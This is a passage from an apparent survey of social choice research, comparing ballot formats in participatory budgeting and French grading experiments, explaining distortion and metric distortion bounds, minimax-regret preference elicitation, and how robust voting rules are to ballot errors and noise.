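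To see whether the second ballots were meaningful, Gelauff and Goel measured how many dollars of spending each person's two ballots had in common. They then compared this overlap with the overlap between the person's official ballot and each other voter's second ballot. In most of the 26 elections, the typical voter's official ballot matched their own second ballot at least as well as it matched anyone else's. On average across all voters, a person's own second ballot matched their official ballot at least as well as 91% of the second ballots did.

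This shows that people didn't fill in the second ballot at random, but it doesn't show that their two ballots were nearly the same. The measure is relative and ties count in favour of a match, so a voter whose two ballots had only half their spending in common would still get a perfect score if nobody else's ballot came closer.

The projects people chose differed between ballots, mainly in cost. In 17 elections, the same voters filled in both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot. The average project they chose was significantly more expensive on the approval ballot in 13 of these elections and significantly cheaper in two. The gap averaged 4.1% of the city's budget across all 17 elections and reached 14.1% in one.

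The most expensive project on each person's ballot showed no such pattern. It cost significantly more under approval in five elections and significantly less in another five. Gelauff and Goel's explanation is that people with a knapsack ballot first choose the large projects they care about and then have room in the budget only for cheap ones. On an approval ballot, a second large project takes up just one tick, whatever it costs.

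These figures describe individual ballots, not which projects win. Residents could choose cheaper projects on a knapsack ballot than on an approval ballot, and the city could still fund the same projects either way. The order of the ballots could also have affected the figures, since almost all of these voters filled in the approval ballot, which counted, before the knapsack ballot, which didn't.

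### Negative grades in French elections

In elections for a single office, the best comparisons come from France, where researchers set up experimental ballots next to the official ones. During the 2012 presidential election, 2,340 voters filled in an approval ballot and graded the candidates on one of three scales, with the highest total winning. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that people graded differently on a scale of −1, 0 and 1 than on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. The two scales should be equivalent, because adding 1 to every grade on the first gives the second without changing the order of the totals.

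This result had two weaknesses. Each scale was used in a different city, and a blank counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale but the middle grade on the other. Little-known candidates, whom many voters leave blank, would therefore do better on the scale with negative grades even if nobody changed how they voted.

The experiment at the 2017 election fixed both problems. In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) randomly assigned voters at two polling stations in Strasbourg to one of four scales, and told them that a blank would count as the lowest grade. The table below gives the average grades of seven of the eleven candidates on two of these scales, each used by about 250 people, with 1 added to each grade on the negative scale.

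| Candidate | Scale 0, 1, 2 | Scale −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| François Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The negative scale mostly helped minor candidates. All six, including Dupont-Aignan and Cheminade, did significantly better on it. Five of the six also gained when a four-grade scale ran from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 3. Voters who didn't approve of an obscure candidate often gave the lowest grade when it was 0 but avoided it when it was −1. Because a blank counted as −1, they had to tick 0 to avoid giving the lowest grade. Most voters who didn't approve of Le Pen or Fillon still gave them the lowest grade.

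The candidate in first place also changed with the scale, from Mélenchon to Hamon. But with 250 people in each group, the leads were small enough that chance could explain the switch, and Mélenchon led on both four-grade scales. The participants were volunteers from one city, so we can't infer from these scores who would have won in France. The evidence that minor candidates gain is much stronger, but none of them came close to winning.

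The number of grades seems to matter less than whether any are negative. The 2012 experiment showed no clear difference between a scale from 0 to 2 and one from 0 to 20. In 2017, longer scales seemed to favour little-known candidates over divisive ones.

### Information, behaviour or the rule?

Gelauff and Goel used ranking ballots to separate the effect of the information a ballot collects from its effect on how people vote. They turned each person's ranking into an approval ballot by taking the top four projects, and into a knapsack ballot by going down the list and adding every project that still fitted the budget. Both ballots come from the same ranking, so any difference between them is due to the limit each format sets. Over 31 elections, the average project on the approval ballots cost more than the average project on the knapsack ballots, by 1.6% of the city's budget.

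They then compared these calculated knapsack ballots with the ones the same people actually filled in. Both have the same limit, so a difference suggests that people choose differently when they see the budget constraint on the screen. In eight elections, the average project on the real knapsack ballots cost less, by 2% of the budget. The limit and seeing it on the screen therefore seem to matter about equally, although the two figures come from different sets of elections. The calculation also assumes that people follow their ranking strictly, and someone who wanted only one of two similar playgrounds might not.

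Voters' behaviour is the only plausible explanation for the difference in results between the French grading scales. Both scales offer the same number of grades and the rule adds them up in the same way, so voters could have expressed the same opinions on either.

The choice of counting rule can affect the outcome more than the choice of ballot, as Yang and colleagues found in Zurich. Gelauff and Goel applied 12 ways of counting to identical rankings and compared how each would divide the budget. Their similarity score is 1 when two divisions match and 0 when they have no project in common. The average score was 0.76 between counting only first choices and counting the top five as approvals, and 0.71 between counting only first choices and converting the rankings to knapsack ballots. Different versions of the Borda rule scored 0.90 or above against one another.

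The Zurich experiment suggests that switching between ballots that let people choose only a handful of projects will usually change one marginal project or none. Larger changes are more likely when a city removes the limit on approvals, or when it uses greedy selection and two expensive projects are nearly tied. None of these studies counts how often a different ballot would have changed the winners of an official vote, though the Zurich experiment comes closest.

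## How much welfare is lost when the ballot leaves information out?

The Zurich experiment shows whether two ballots produce the same winners, but it doesn't measure how good those winners are. Two ballots can produce the same poor winner if both leave out how strongly people feel. Distortion measures how much welfare could be lost because this information is missing.

### The same rankings, opposite intensities

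Suppose six of ten participants prefer A to B and the other four prefer B to A. Both rows of this table fit those rankings.

| A's six supporters | B's four supporters | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for A, 0 for B | 0 for A, 1 for B | **60** | 4 |
| 1 for A, 0 for B | 0 for A, 10 for B | 6 | **40** |

Majority rule elects A either way. A is the better choice if A's supporters feel strongly, but if B's supporters do, B would have provided about 6.7 times as much welfare. A rule that elected B instead would risk a larger loss, because A would have provided 15 times as much welfare if A's supporters felt strongly.

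Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, give the formal definition. Let *ρ* be the profile of ballots, *f* the aggregation rule, and sw(*x*, *v*) the social welfare of a result *x* when people's utilities are *v*. Then

dist(*f*, *ρ*) = sup over *v* of [ maxₓ sw(*x*, *v*) / sw(*f*(*ρ*), *v*) ],

where *v* ranges over all utilities that could have produced the ballots. The rule's overall distortion is the highest value over all profiles. A value of 1 means that the rule never loses any welfare. If the rule uses a lottery, its expected welfare goes in the denominator.

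With no limit on utilities, distortion is infinite. If B's four supporters valued B at 1,000 each, B would provide 667 times as much welfare as A, but the ballots would look the same. Theorists therefore need an assumption that puts everyone on a common scale. One option is to assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. The worst case for A is then when its supporters are nearly indifferent and B's care only about B, as in the earlier example with evenly split participants. Here A provides a total utility of 3 and B provides 7, a ratio of only 7/3.

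The loss can be much larger with more alternatives. Under plurality with *m* alternatives and *n* participants, at least *n*/*m* participants rank the winner first, and each values it at 1/*m* or more, so its welfare is at least *n*/*m*². No alternative can have welfare above *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*². *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reports that no deterministic rule (one that leaves nothing to chance) can make distortion grow more slowly than this, even if it uses full rankings. With lotteries, the best achievable distortion grows only like √*m*.

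Even drawing a winner at random, without looking at the ballots, gives a guarantee of *m*, which is better than *m*², because the measure averages over all possible draws, including the lucky ones. Only one draw takes place, though, and its result can be worse than that average.

### Preferences as distances

The other common assumption is that participants and alternatives are points in some space, and that a person's loss from an alternative equals their distance to it. The space could be a city where residents choose the site of a library, or a political spectrum. The organiser sees only each person's ranking of the alternatives from nearest to farthest. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio of the total loss from the chosen alternative to the total loss from the best one.

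An example with two voters shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose A and B are 4 km apart, one voter prefers A, and the other prefers B. If the rule picks B, the first voter may live at A and the second halfway between A and B. The voters' total distance to A is then 0 + 2 = 2 km, and their total distance to B is 4 + 2 = 6 km. If the rule picks A, the mirror image of this arrangement makes the total distance to A three times the total distance to B. Tossing a coin gives an expected total distance of 4 km in either arrangement, which is twice the minimum.

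The welfare loss is limited if a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is the distance between them. Suppose at least half the voters prefer A to B. Those who prefer B are farther from A than from B by at most the distance between A and B. Every voter who prefers A is at least half that distance from B. Since at least as many voters prefer A as prefer B, the total distance from voters to A is at most three times the total distance to B.

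With more than two alternatives, a majority may prefer another alternative to whichever one wins, so this argument is no longer enough. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can still achieve 3, so the bound is exact. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, that also achieves 3. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing one point from their least favorite alternative that still has points, and the last alternative to run out of points wins.

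In the example with nine participants, A starts with 4 points, B with 2 and C with 3. If A's supporters go first, they remove all of C's points and one of B's points. C's three supporters and one of B's supporters then remove A's four points, so B wins.

*Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) derives a formula for the worst-case ratio of each possible winner. For these nine rankings, the ratio is 3.5 for A, 2.6 for B and about 2.7 for C. B's worst case occurs when A's four supporters are exactly at A and the other five people are halfway between A and B. If A and B are one unit apart, the total distance from the nine people is 2.5 to A and 6.5 to B.

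This favours B, although B provided the least welfare when we treated the ratings as utilities. The results differ because those ratings can't be distances. B's supporters rate B at 10 and C at 9, so if each point below 10 is a unit of distance, they are at B, and C is 1 unit away. C's supporters rate C at 10 and B at 1, so they are at C, and B is 9 units away. B and C can't be both 1 and 9 units apart. The distance assumption therefore rules out a situation that seems ordinary, in which one group would happily accept a second group's favourite, but the second group wouldn't accept the first's.

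### How far can a lottery go?

Since a coin toss achieves 2 in the two-voter case, researchers conjectured that some lottery could guarantee 2 in every election. Charikar and Ramakrishnan disproved this by showing that with many candidates, no rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126. The best known guarantee has fallen from 3 to 2.753, then to 2.5, and then to 2.1441 in Shah's preprint. Shah obtained the proofs with the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol and checked them himself.

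Shah's rule builds on maximal lotteries, which date back to the 1960s. A maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of winning, chosen so that a random voter prefers any particular rival to the drawn winner at most half the time. A stricter version compares the rival with the voter's favourite among *k* independent draws, and requires the rival to win at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the time. Shah makes *k* random and looks for a single lottery for which the rival wins no more often than the average of 1/(*k* + 1). To get 2.1441, he sets *k* to 1, 2, 9 or 10 with suitable probabilities. The repeated draws are only used to define the lottery, and the election itself draws once.

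Changing the number of draws won't close the remaining gap, because Shah proves that for any fixed distribution of draws, the ratio exceeds 2.136 in some election. For most public decisions, this gap matters less than whether people would accept a lottery at all. The guarantee also holds only on average. In the two-voter example, either result of the coin flip can still produce a winner whose cost is three times the minimum.

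### Shorter and richer ballots

Few voters want to rank thirty candidates, so many elections ask only for the top few. Sun and Zhu work out what this costs a deterministic rule. If voters name only a favourite, the worst-case ratio for a winner with a share *s* of the votes is 2/*s* − 1. Applied to the nine participants, this changes which alternative is safest:

| Ballot | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
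| Favourite only | **3.5** | 8 | 5 |
| Full ranking | 3.5 | **2.6** | 2.7 |

With *m* candidates, the best guaranteed ratio is 2*m* − 1 if voters name one favourite, and *m* − 1 if they rank their top two and there are at least six candidates. In a ten-candidate race, the ratio is 19 with one name, 9 with two and 3 with a full ranking. If the ballot has *k* places, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below (2*m* − *k*)/*k*. With 20 candidates, a five-place ballot like New York City's can leave a ratio of 7 or more.

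If the organiser is willing to pick the winner by lottery, knowing only each voter's favourite is enough to guarantee 3 − 2/*m*, which is slightly better than any deterministic rule can guarantee with full rankings.

For approval ballots, the guarantee depends on how readily voters approve candidates. Pierczyński and Skowron assume that each voter approves every candidate within a certain distance, which is the same for all voters. If between a quarter and half of the voters approve the best candidate, the ratio is at most 3. It can reach 9 if only 10% approve the best candidate, and 11 if 90% do. An organiser can't easily aim for between a quarter and half, because the ballots don't show which candidate is best.

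Ballots could also let voters mark where in their ranking a strong preference lies. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as strong if the nearer alternative is at most *α* times as far from the voter as the next one on the ballot, for example half as far. In the two-voter example, the voter who lives at A would have to mark a strong preference and the voter at the midpoint couldn't, so the ballots would show which arrangement was the true one.

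This improves the guarantee only if voters must mark every strong preference. If marking is optional, an unmarked ballot gives no information about intensity, and the guarantee stays at 3. Even when marking is compulsory, it helps mainly if the marks appear near the top of the ballots. With *α* = 1/2, Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound of 2 for two alternatives, 2.2 for four and about 2.88 for ten. But for ten alternatives and the same *α*, they also find elections where ignoring the marks voters have made multiplies the worst-case ratio by about 2.8, whether marking is compulsory or not.

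Organisers can also ask people for a few exact utilities on top of their rankings. When each person's utilities add up to 1, asking for one of them reduces the growth of a deterministic rule's distortion from *m*² to *m*. If the number of questions per person is proportional to log² *m*, distortion stops growing with *m*. These results assume that people can state exact utilities, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on pricing gambles.

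### Four ballots for one budget

Benadè and colleagues use distortion to compare ballots for participatory budgeting. They assume that each resident's utilities for all projects add up to 1, and pair each ballot with its best possible rule so that a poor rule doesn't make a ballot look bad. A ballot can ask residents to choose their favourite set of projects within the budget (knapsack), rank projects by value, rank them by value for money, or approve every project whose value exceeds a threshold. For the threshold ballot, they suggest asking residents to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and to select all that would receive at least 100.

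The table shows how the distortion grows with the number of projects, *m*, leaving out constant factors.

| Ballot | Without a lottery | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | at least 2ᵐ/√*m* | *m* |
| Ranking by value | *m*² | between √*m* and √*m* log *m* |
| Ranking by value for money | unlimited | between √*m* and √*m* log *m* |
| Approval, fixed threshold | at most *m*² with threshold 1/*m* | at least √*m* |
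| Approval, random threshold | not studied | between log *m*/log log *m* and log² *m* |

A small example shows why knapsack ballots do exponentially badly without a lottery. Suppose ten projects each cost a fifth of the budget, and 252 residents submit every possible set of five, one each. Whichever five projects the city funds, 251 residents listed at least one project that it left out, and each may care only about that project. If so, funding the other five would have given all 251 everything they wanted for the same money.

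A lottery avoids this disaster, but the knapsack ballot then has the same growth rate as a random draw that ignores the ballots.

Threshold approval does better because its ballots directly measure how strongly voters value projects, but a fixed threshold can hide large differences in value. Suppose there are 100 projects, the city can afford only one, and the threshold is 100 points. Every voter might value the same project at 500 points and the same five others at 100 each, and so approve all six. The six would look equal on the ballots, whereas a threshold of 250 would have singled out the best. Benadè and colleagues therefore draw the threshold at random, which gives it a reasonable chance of falling between the best project's value and the others', whatever those values are.

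They also tested the ballots on data from budgeting votes in Boston in 2015 and 2016, measuring the average loss instead of the worst case, and threshold approval again did best. But it didn't stand out when Fairstein and colleagues had real participants vote in their imaginary city, where the method of equal shares picked nearly the same projects whichever ballot people used.

The theoretical advantage might not carry over for several reasons. Participants saw a fixed threshold, which has the same √*m* lower bound as a ranking, while the logarithmic guarantee needs a random threshold. The theory also pairs each ballot with a rule designed to minimise distortion, whereas the experiment used greedy selection and equal shares. The experiment measured whether the winners changed, not how much welfare they provided, so it doesn't contradict the theory.

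Growth rates describe distortion when the number of projects, *m*, is very large, but these elections had only 10 or 20 projects. For 16 projects, the proof for random thresholds guarantees only that the distortion is at most 258, while funding one project at random guarantees at most 16. The true distortion may be far below 258, but the theorem gives little reason to expect an advantage from random thresholds in a vote of this size.

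### Asking only the questions that matter

An organiser can start from incomplete rankings and ask further questions only as needed, instead of settling on one ballot in advance. Lu and Boutilier (2020) take this approach in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*. They measure loss by the score that the voting rule assigns, such as the Borda score, so their method doesn't require utilities.

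An alternative's maximum regret is the largest amount by which some other alternative could beat it, across every way of completing the rankings. The minimax regret choice is the alternative with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the organiser wants to find the Borda winner for the nine participants but knows only their favourites. Four people favour A, two favour B and three favour C. To find how far C could be ahead of A, we complete the rankings in C's favour. A's supporters put C second, which gives A a lead of 4 points. C's supporters put A last, which gives C 6 points more than A, and B's supporters put C second and A last, which adds 2. C could therefore be ahead by as much as 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 points. The calculation is the same for the other pairs.

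| Chosen winner | Most A could lead by | Most B could lead by | Most C could lead by | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 | **4** |
| B | 9 | – | 8 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 5 | – | 7 |

A is the minimax regret choice, and C is the rival that could beat it by the most. The organiser should next ask the question whose answer could most reduce C's possible lead over A. Asking an A supporter to compare B and C could reduce it by 1 point. Asking a B supporter to compare A and C could reduce it by 2 points, because the answer might reverse the order of A and C, so the organiser asks the B supporter.

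In the example, both B supporters prefer C to A. Their answers leave A's regret unchanged but reduce C's from 7 to 3, so C becomes the choice. The full rankings give B 11 points and A and C 8 each, so C is 3 points behind, the most the guarantee allows. The organiser could stop here if a loss of 3 points is acceptable. The organiser would need the full rankings of at least six of the nine people to be certain that B at least ties for first place.

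Real preferences have more regularities that the method can exploit. Lu and Boutilier simulated it using existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and it identified the Borda winner with certainty after an average of 11.8 comparisons per person. Random questions took 20.6, and sorting each full ranking would take about 25. On ballots from the 2002 Irish election, with 12 candidates, the method needed 18.6 comparisons per voter to be certain of the winner, against 31.2 for random questions. But the maximum regret had fallen to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons, a level that random questions took 24 to reach.

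The minimax regret choice is sometimes an alternative that can't win. In an example by Lu and Boutilier where voters approve their top two, suppose *b* is certain to receive 20 approvals and one of *a* and *c* is certain to receive at least 21, but the organiser doesn't know which. *b* could fall 11 approvals short of the winner, while *a* or *c* could fall 21 short. The minimax regret choice is therefore *b*, even though it loses however the ballots are completed. Someone who cares only about electing the rightful winner would choose differently.

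### How much weight should the worst case carry?

Distortion and minimax regret both measure the loss under the least favourable preferences that fit the answers, however unlikely these are. No real city will have 252 residents whose preferences are spread evenly over every possible set of projects. A ballot with a poor guarantee may therefore work well in practice, and we can infer little about the typical loss from a guarantee of 3. Worst cases are more useful for showing which losses a ballot can't rule out, and why.

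Both ways of putting people on a common scale have drawbacks. Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 gives each person equal weight, so someone who barely cares about any of the projects counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on one. Representing preferences as distances avoids this but rules out preferences like those of the nine participants. Shah notes that rules designed for one model can do badly in the other, although some rules come close to the best guarantees in both.

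Analyses of budgets also assume that the value of a set of projects is the sum of their separate values. Aziz and Shah (2020), in *Participatory Budgeting*, consider this reasonable when projects are independent. But it overstates the value of two playgrounds on the same street, because a family might use only one.

The results so far also assume that people's answers are accurate. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, drop this assumption and let voters rank candidates partly at random. In their main example, a voter at distance *d*(A) from A and *d*(B) from B ranks A higher with probability

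1 / (1 + (*d*(A)/*d*(B))^*θ*).

A larger *θ* means fewer mistakes. With *θ* = 2, a voter ranks a candidate who is twice as far away above the nearer one a fifth of the time. This makes a big difference to which rules look good when there are many voters:

| Rule | Accurate rankings | Random errors, *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator (a random voter's favourite wins) | 3 | grows at least like √*m* |
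| Plurality Veto | 3 | grows at least like *m*^(1/3) |
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2*m* − 1 | stays below a constant |
| Plurality | 2*m* − 1 | grows in proportion to *m* |

Errors can improve Copeland's and Borda's guarantees because people make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so the errors reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose a large crowd replaces each voter in the two-voter worst case, so that half the voters are at A and half are at the midpoint between A and B. If the voters at the midpoint all rank B first, the vote is tied and the rule may elect B. If they choose at random instead, they split evenly, and A wins with about 75% of the vote.

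Random errors in rankings can instead hurt rules that rely on first places, because many small chances of error add up. Suppose every voter is 1 km from the best candidate and 9 km from each of 100 others. With accurate rankings, the random dictator rule always elects the best candidate. In the random model with *θ* = 2, a voter ranks any given distant candidate above the best one only about 1% of the time, but 55% of ballots have some distant candidate in first place. The expected distance from voters to the winner is then about 5.4 times the minimum. Head-to-head votes are much less vulnerable, since the best candidate wins each of them with about 99% of the vote.

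These improvements depend on voters making fewer errors as the difference in distance grows, and making them independently of one another. Errors caused by a confusing ballot layout are not independent.

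## How many mistaken answers does it take to change the result?

Swapping two neighbouring candidates is about the smallest mistake a voter can make in a ranking. Procaccia and colleagues model each error as a swap of a randomly chosen pair of neighbours on a randomly chosen ballot. They measure a voting rule's robustness as the probability that the winner stays the same, for the set of ballots where that probability is lowest.

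These swaps are also hard to detect. Suppose a computer stores each ranking as a yes or no for every pair of alternatives, and one of these answers flips by accident. If the two alternatives are neighbours, the result is another valid ranking. Otherwise the answers contain a cycle, such as X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, and the computer can reject the ballot.

### One swap in the worst case

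Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. Let *m* be the number of alternatives and *a* the number of places after which the points drop. Plurality has one drop, after first place, so *a* = 1. Borda has a drop after every place but the last, so *a* = *m* − 1.

Each ballot has *m* − 1 pairs of neighbours, and swapping a pair changes the scores only if there is a drop between them. The other *m* − 1 − *a* swaps are harmless, so on any profile the winner survives one random swap with probability at least

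(*m* − 1 − *a*) / (*m* − 1).

To show that the guarantee can't be much better, Procaccia and colleagues divide *n* voters into *m* equal groups and shift the ranking by one place from each group to the next. Every alternative then appears equally often in every place, so all of them tie, and a tie-break picks the winner. Any swap across a drop gives an extra point or more to the alternative that moves up, which therefore wins. The result stays the same only if that alternative was already the winner, which is true of one in *m* of these swaps. Of the *n*(*m* − 1) possible swaps, *an* cross a drop and *an*(*m* − 1)/*m* change the winner. The winner therefore survives with probability

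1 − *a*/*m* = (*m* − *a*) / *m*.

The table gives the worst-case chance that the result stays the same after one swap, for these and other rules. Veto elects the alternative with the fewest last places. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some alternative has been counted on more than half the ballots. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is best.

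| Rule | Worst-case survival | With ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1) to (*m* − 1)/*m* | 89% to 90% |
| Bucklin | at least (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1) | at least 89% |
| Plurality with a runoff | at least (*m* − 5/2)/(*m* − 1) | at least 83% |
| Copeland, maximin | at most 1/(*m* − 1) | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 1/*m* | at most 10% |

A single mistake can change the winner under Copeland's rule when half the voters have one ranking and the other half have its exact reverse. Every head-to-head vote is then tied, so moving any alternative up one place on one ballot makes it win a head-to-head vote and therefore the election.

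The number of voters doesn't appear in any of these bounds, and a perfect tie among a million voters is as easy to break as one among ten.

If one swap leaves the winner unchanged with probability at least *r* on every profile, *k* swaps leave it unchanged with probability at least *r*^*k*. For plurality with ten alternatives, this guarantees a probability of 55% for five swaps, 31% for ten and 0.3% for fifty. Fifty swaps would be few in a city election, so the guarantee is useful only for a handful of errors. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that every rule fails a worst-case analysis when there are many errors, and suggest studying the average case too.

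### The nine participants again

Of the nine participants, four rank the alternatives A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. A wins under plurality with 4 votes to C's 3 and B's 2. Swapping the top two alternatives in one participant's ranking can produce a tie. If a B supporter puts C first, A and C have 4 votes each, and if an A supporter puts B first, all three alternatives have 3. Two such swaps can change the winner. For example, if both B supporters put C first, C beats A by 5 votes to 4.

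Under Borda, B leads with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. A swap moves one point between two alternatives, so it can cut B's 3-point lead by at most 2, and no single swap can produce a tie. But if two of C's supporters put A above B, A wins with 10 points to B's 9.

An attacker would choose those swaps deliberately, but mistakes happen at random. Of the 18 possible single swaps, two for each ballot, six produce a tie under plurality and none do under Borda. After two random swaps, a different alternative wins outright 18% of the time under plurality and 11% of the time under Borda. Borda is therefore more robust for these nine people, although with three alternatives its worst-case survival rate is at most 1/3 and plurality's is at least 1/2.

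### Why simulated elections favour Borda

Boehmer and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters. They added noise using the Mallows model, in which each additional swap makes a noisy ballot less likely by a constant factor *φ*. They rescaled *φ* to a noise level from 0 (no noise) to 1 (completely random ballots), so that the expected number of swaps rises in proportion to the level. Computing a candidate's exact chance of winning is intractable, so they generated 500 noisy copies of each election at each noise level and counted how often each candidate won.

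In the elections where voters agreed least, the original winner's chance of winning fell below half at an average noise level of about 0.2 under plurality and single transferable vote, and about 0.4 under Borda, Copeland and Bucklin. With ten candidates, these levels mean about 4.5 and 9 swaps per ballot.

Boehmer and colleagues explain this with what they call hidden contenders. One is *b* in the earlier election, where *a* leads *b* by 50 first places to 49, *a*'s supporters all rank *b* second, and *b*'s supporters all rank *a* last. With ten candidates, a single random swap makes *b* the plurality winner 5.6% of the time. Under Borda, *b* already wins by at least 99 points, and overtaking it would take at least 50 swaps. Plurality counts only first places, so *b*'s many second places affect the result only when errors turn some of them into first places.

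The two studies don't contradict each other. Procaccia and colleagues measure the effect of one error on a perfect tie, where plurality benefits from ignoring most swaps. Boehmer and colleagues add hundreds of errors to elections that usually have a clear leader. Whether the winner changes then depends on the size of the lead relative to the total disturbance, and a lead based on whole rankings tends to be safer than one based on first places alone. The second study seems more relevant to an ordinary election with scattered mistakes.

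The number of mistakes needed depends on the electorate, however. Suppose 52 voters rank ten candidates from 1 to 10 and 48 rank them from 10 to 1. Candidate 1 wins under both Copeland and single transferable vote. Under Copeland, candidate 2 wins if three of the 52 voters swap their top two. The same swaps don't change the winner under single transferable vote, because candidate 2 still has too few first places to avoid elimination. For candidate 10 to win, three of the 52 voters would have to move it from last place to first, which takes each of them nine swaps of neighbouring candidates. Boehmer and colleagues argue that a fragile winner is more reasonable here, because the result depends on a small difference in size between two camps.

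### Racing seasons and parliaments

Boehmer and colleagues also tested real results, starting with the 38 Formula 1 championships from 1981 to 2018, where they treated each race as a ballot ranking the drivers. On average, the champion's chance of winning fell below half at a noise level of 0.36, but in eight seasons a level below 0.1 was enough. In 2007, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. Swapping two neighbouring finishers in one random race would have cost him the title 5.6% of the time, and making an average of five swaps over the season would have cost him it 22% of the time.

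The 1994 champion also won by a single point. He won eight races, came second in two, and didn't finish or take part in the other six. Because he won most of the races he finished, he had little to gain from errors, and ten of the 12 possible swaps involving him would have given his rival the title. At moderate noise levels the rival was consistently the more likely champion, which Boehmer and colleagues take as a sign that the real result owed more to luck than to merit.

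Political results were much more robust. For 1,317 Polish city councils elected in 2014, Boehmer and colleagues treated each constituency as a ballot ranking the parties, and the party with the most seats as the winner. The average threshold was 0.78, and only seven of the 1,193 councils without a tie for first place had a threshold below 0.2. Ten of the twelve British general elections from 1974 to 2019 had a threshold of at least 0.9. The clear exception was February 1974, when Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. Labour would have lost its lead 12% of the time after an average of 13 random swaps across the 635 constituencies, and more than half the time after about 89.

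A swap here reverses the order of two parties in a whole constituency. That might take one misrecorded vote or ten thousand, and both kinds of swap are equally likely in the model. These figures therefore don't measure how many voters' mistakes it would take to change an election result.

The winning margin is only a rough guide to fragility. Its correlation with the threshold was 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils, where it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Some of the mismatch in Formula 1 may come from changes to the points system, since a win was worth 10 points in 2007 and 25 in 2010. But even under the same system, the 2010 result was much more fragile than the 2016 result, although the champion won by six points in 2010 and five in 2016. In the Polish town of Księżpol, a party's one-seat lead was very robust, because robustness also depends on how many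 constituencies could easily have gone the other way.

### Errors in a large electorate

In the earlier example of a large electorate voting at random between two alternatives, machines that misrecorded 1% of votes changed the majority winner about 6% of the time. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* gives the general formula. If machines misrecord each vote independently with probability *δ*, the winner changes with probability close to

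(1/π) arccos(1 − 2*δ*).

For small *δ* this is about (2/π)√*δ*. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.25% therefore only halves the risk, from 6.4% to 3.2%.

The risk is this high because random voting makes nearly every election close. If 10,000 people instead split 51% to 49%, the margin is 200 votes. A 1% error rate typically shifts that margin by about 20 votes, so the chance of changing the winner is negligible.

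Dividing the voters into districts increases the risk. Suppose the winner is whoever carries most of a large number of equal districts. With random voting, 1% errors change each district's winner with probability 6.4%. Using 6.4% as *δ* in the formula gives a 16% chance that the national result changes. Adding more levels increases the risk further. Suppose 59,049 voters form groups of three, the groups' majority choices form new groups of three, and so on for ten levels. Errors of 1% then change the result more than a quarter of the time. As the number of levels grows, this probability approaches one half, where the recorded result would be no better than a coin toss as a guide to the true one. Mathematicians call a family of rules noise sensitive if the probability approaches one half as the electorate grows, at any fixed error rate, however small.

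*Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory* (Kalai, 2010) links sensitivity to mistaken answers with voting cycles. It identifies a class of rules, called chaotic, among those that decide each pair of alternatives separately. When a small random share of voters change their preferences under a chaotic rule, the new collective preferences are almost uncorrelated with the old ones. Every pattern of head-to-head results is also equally likely. With *m* alternatives, each pattern has probability 2^(−*m*(*m* − 1)/2), according to *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018). Two of the eight patterns for three alternatives are cycles, so a chaotic rule produces a cycle 25% of the time. Majority rule does so about 9% of the time with random rankings.

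*Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves the theorem, mentioned earlier, that majority rule is the most stable rule when every voter's influence is negligible. In a large electorate, no rule of this kind can have a noticeably lower risk than the formula above gives, provided both alternatives have an even chance under random voting. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that only rules close to a weighted majority, in which some votes may count more than others, come near this minimum.

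The theorem assumes errors are independent, so they largely cancel out. Suppose a million voters are evenly split between X and Y. Independent errors at a rate of 1% would typically shift the margin by about 200 votes, but a confusing ballot layout that led 1% of X's supporters to mark Y would shift it by 10,000.

Mistakes can also occur before anyone votes. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* describes an election in which voters respond to random signals, which could be thought of as news stories, in a way that makes their votes tend to agree. This agreement produces large margins, so the result easily survives errors in counting. But small random changes in the signals can give the other side a large margin instead.

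### Adding noise to the worst case

A perfect tie is the worst case for a single error, but it is an unlikely coincidence. Smoothed analysis tests whether a bad case depends on such a coincidence. It starts from the worst possible profile, alters the ballots independently with random noise, and checks whether the problem remains. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) applies this method to many of the standard rules.

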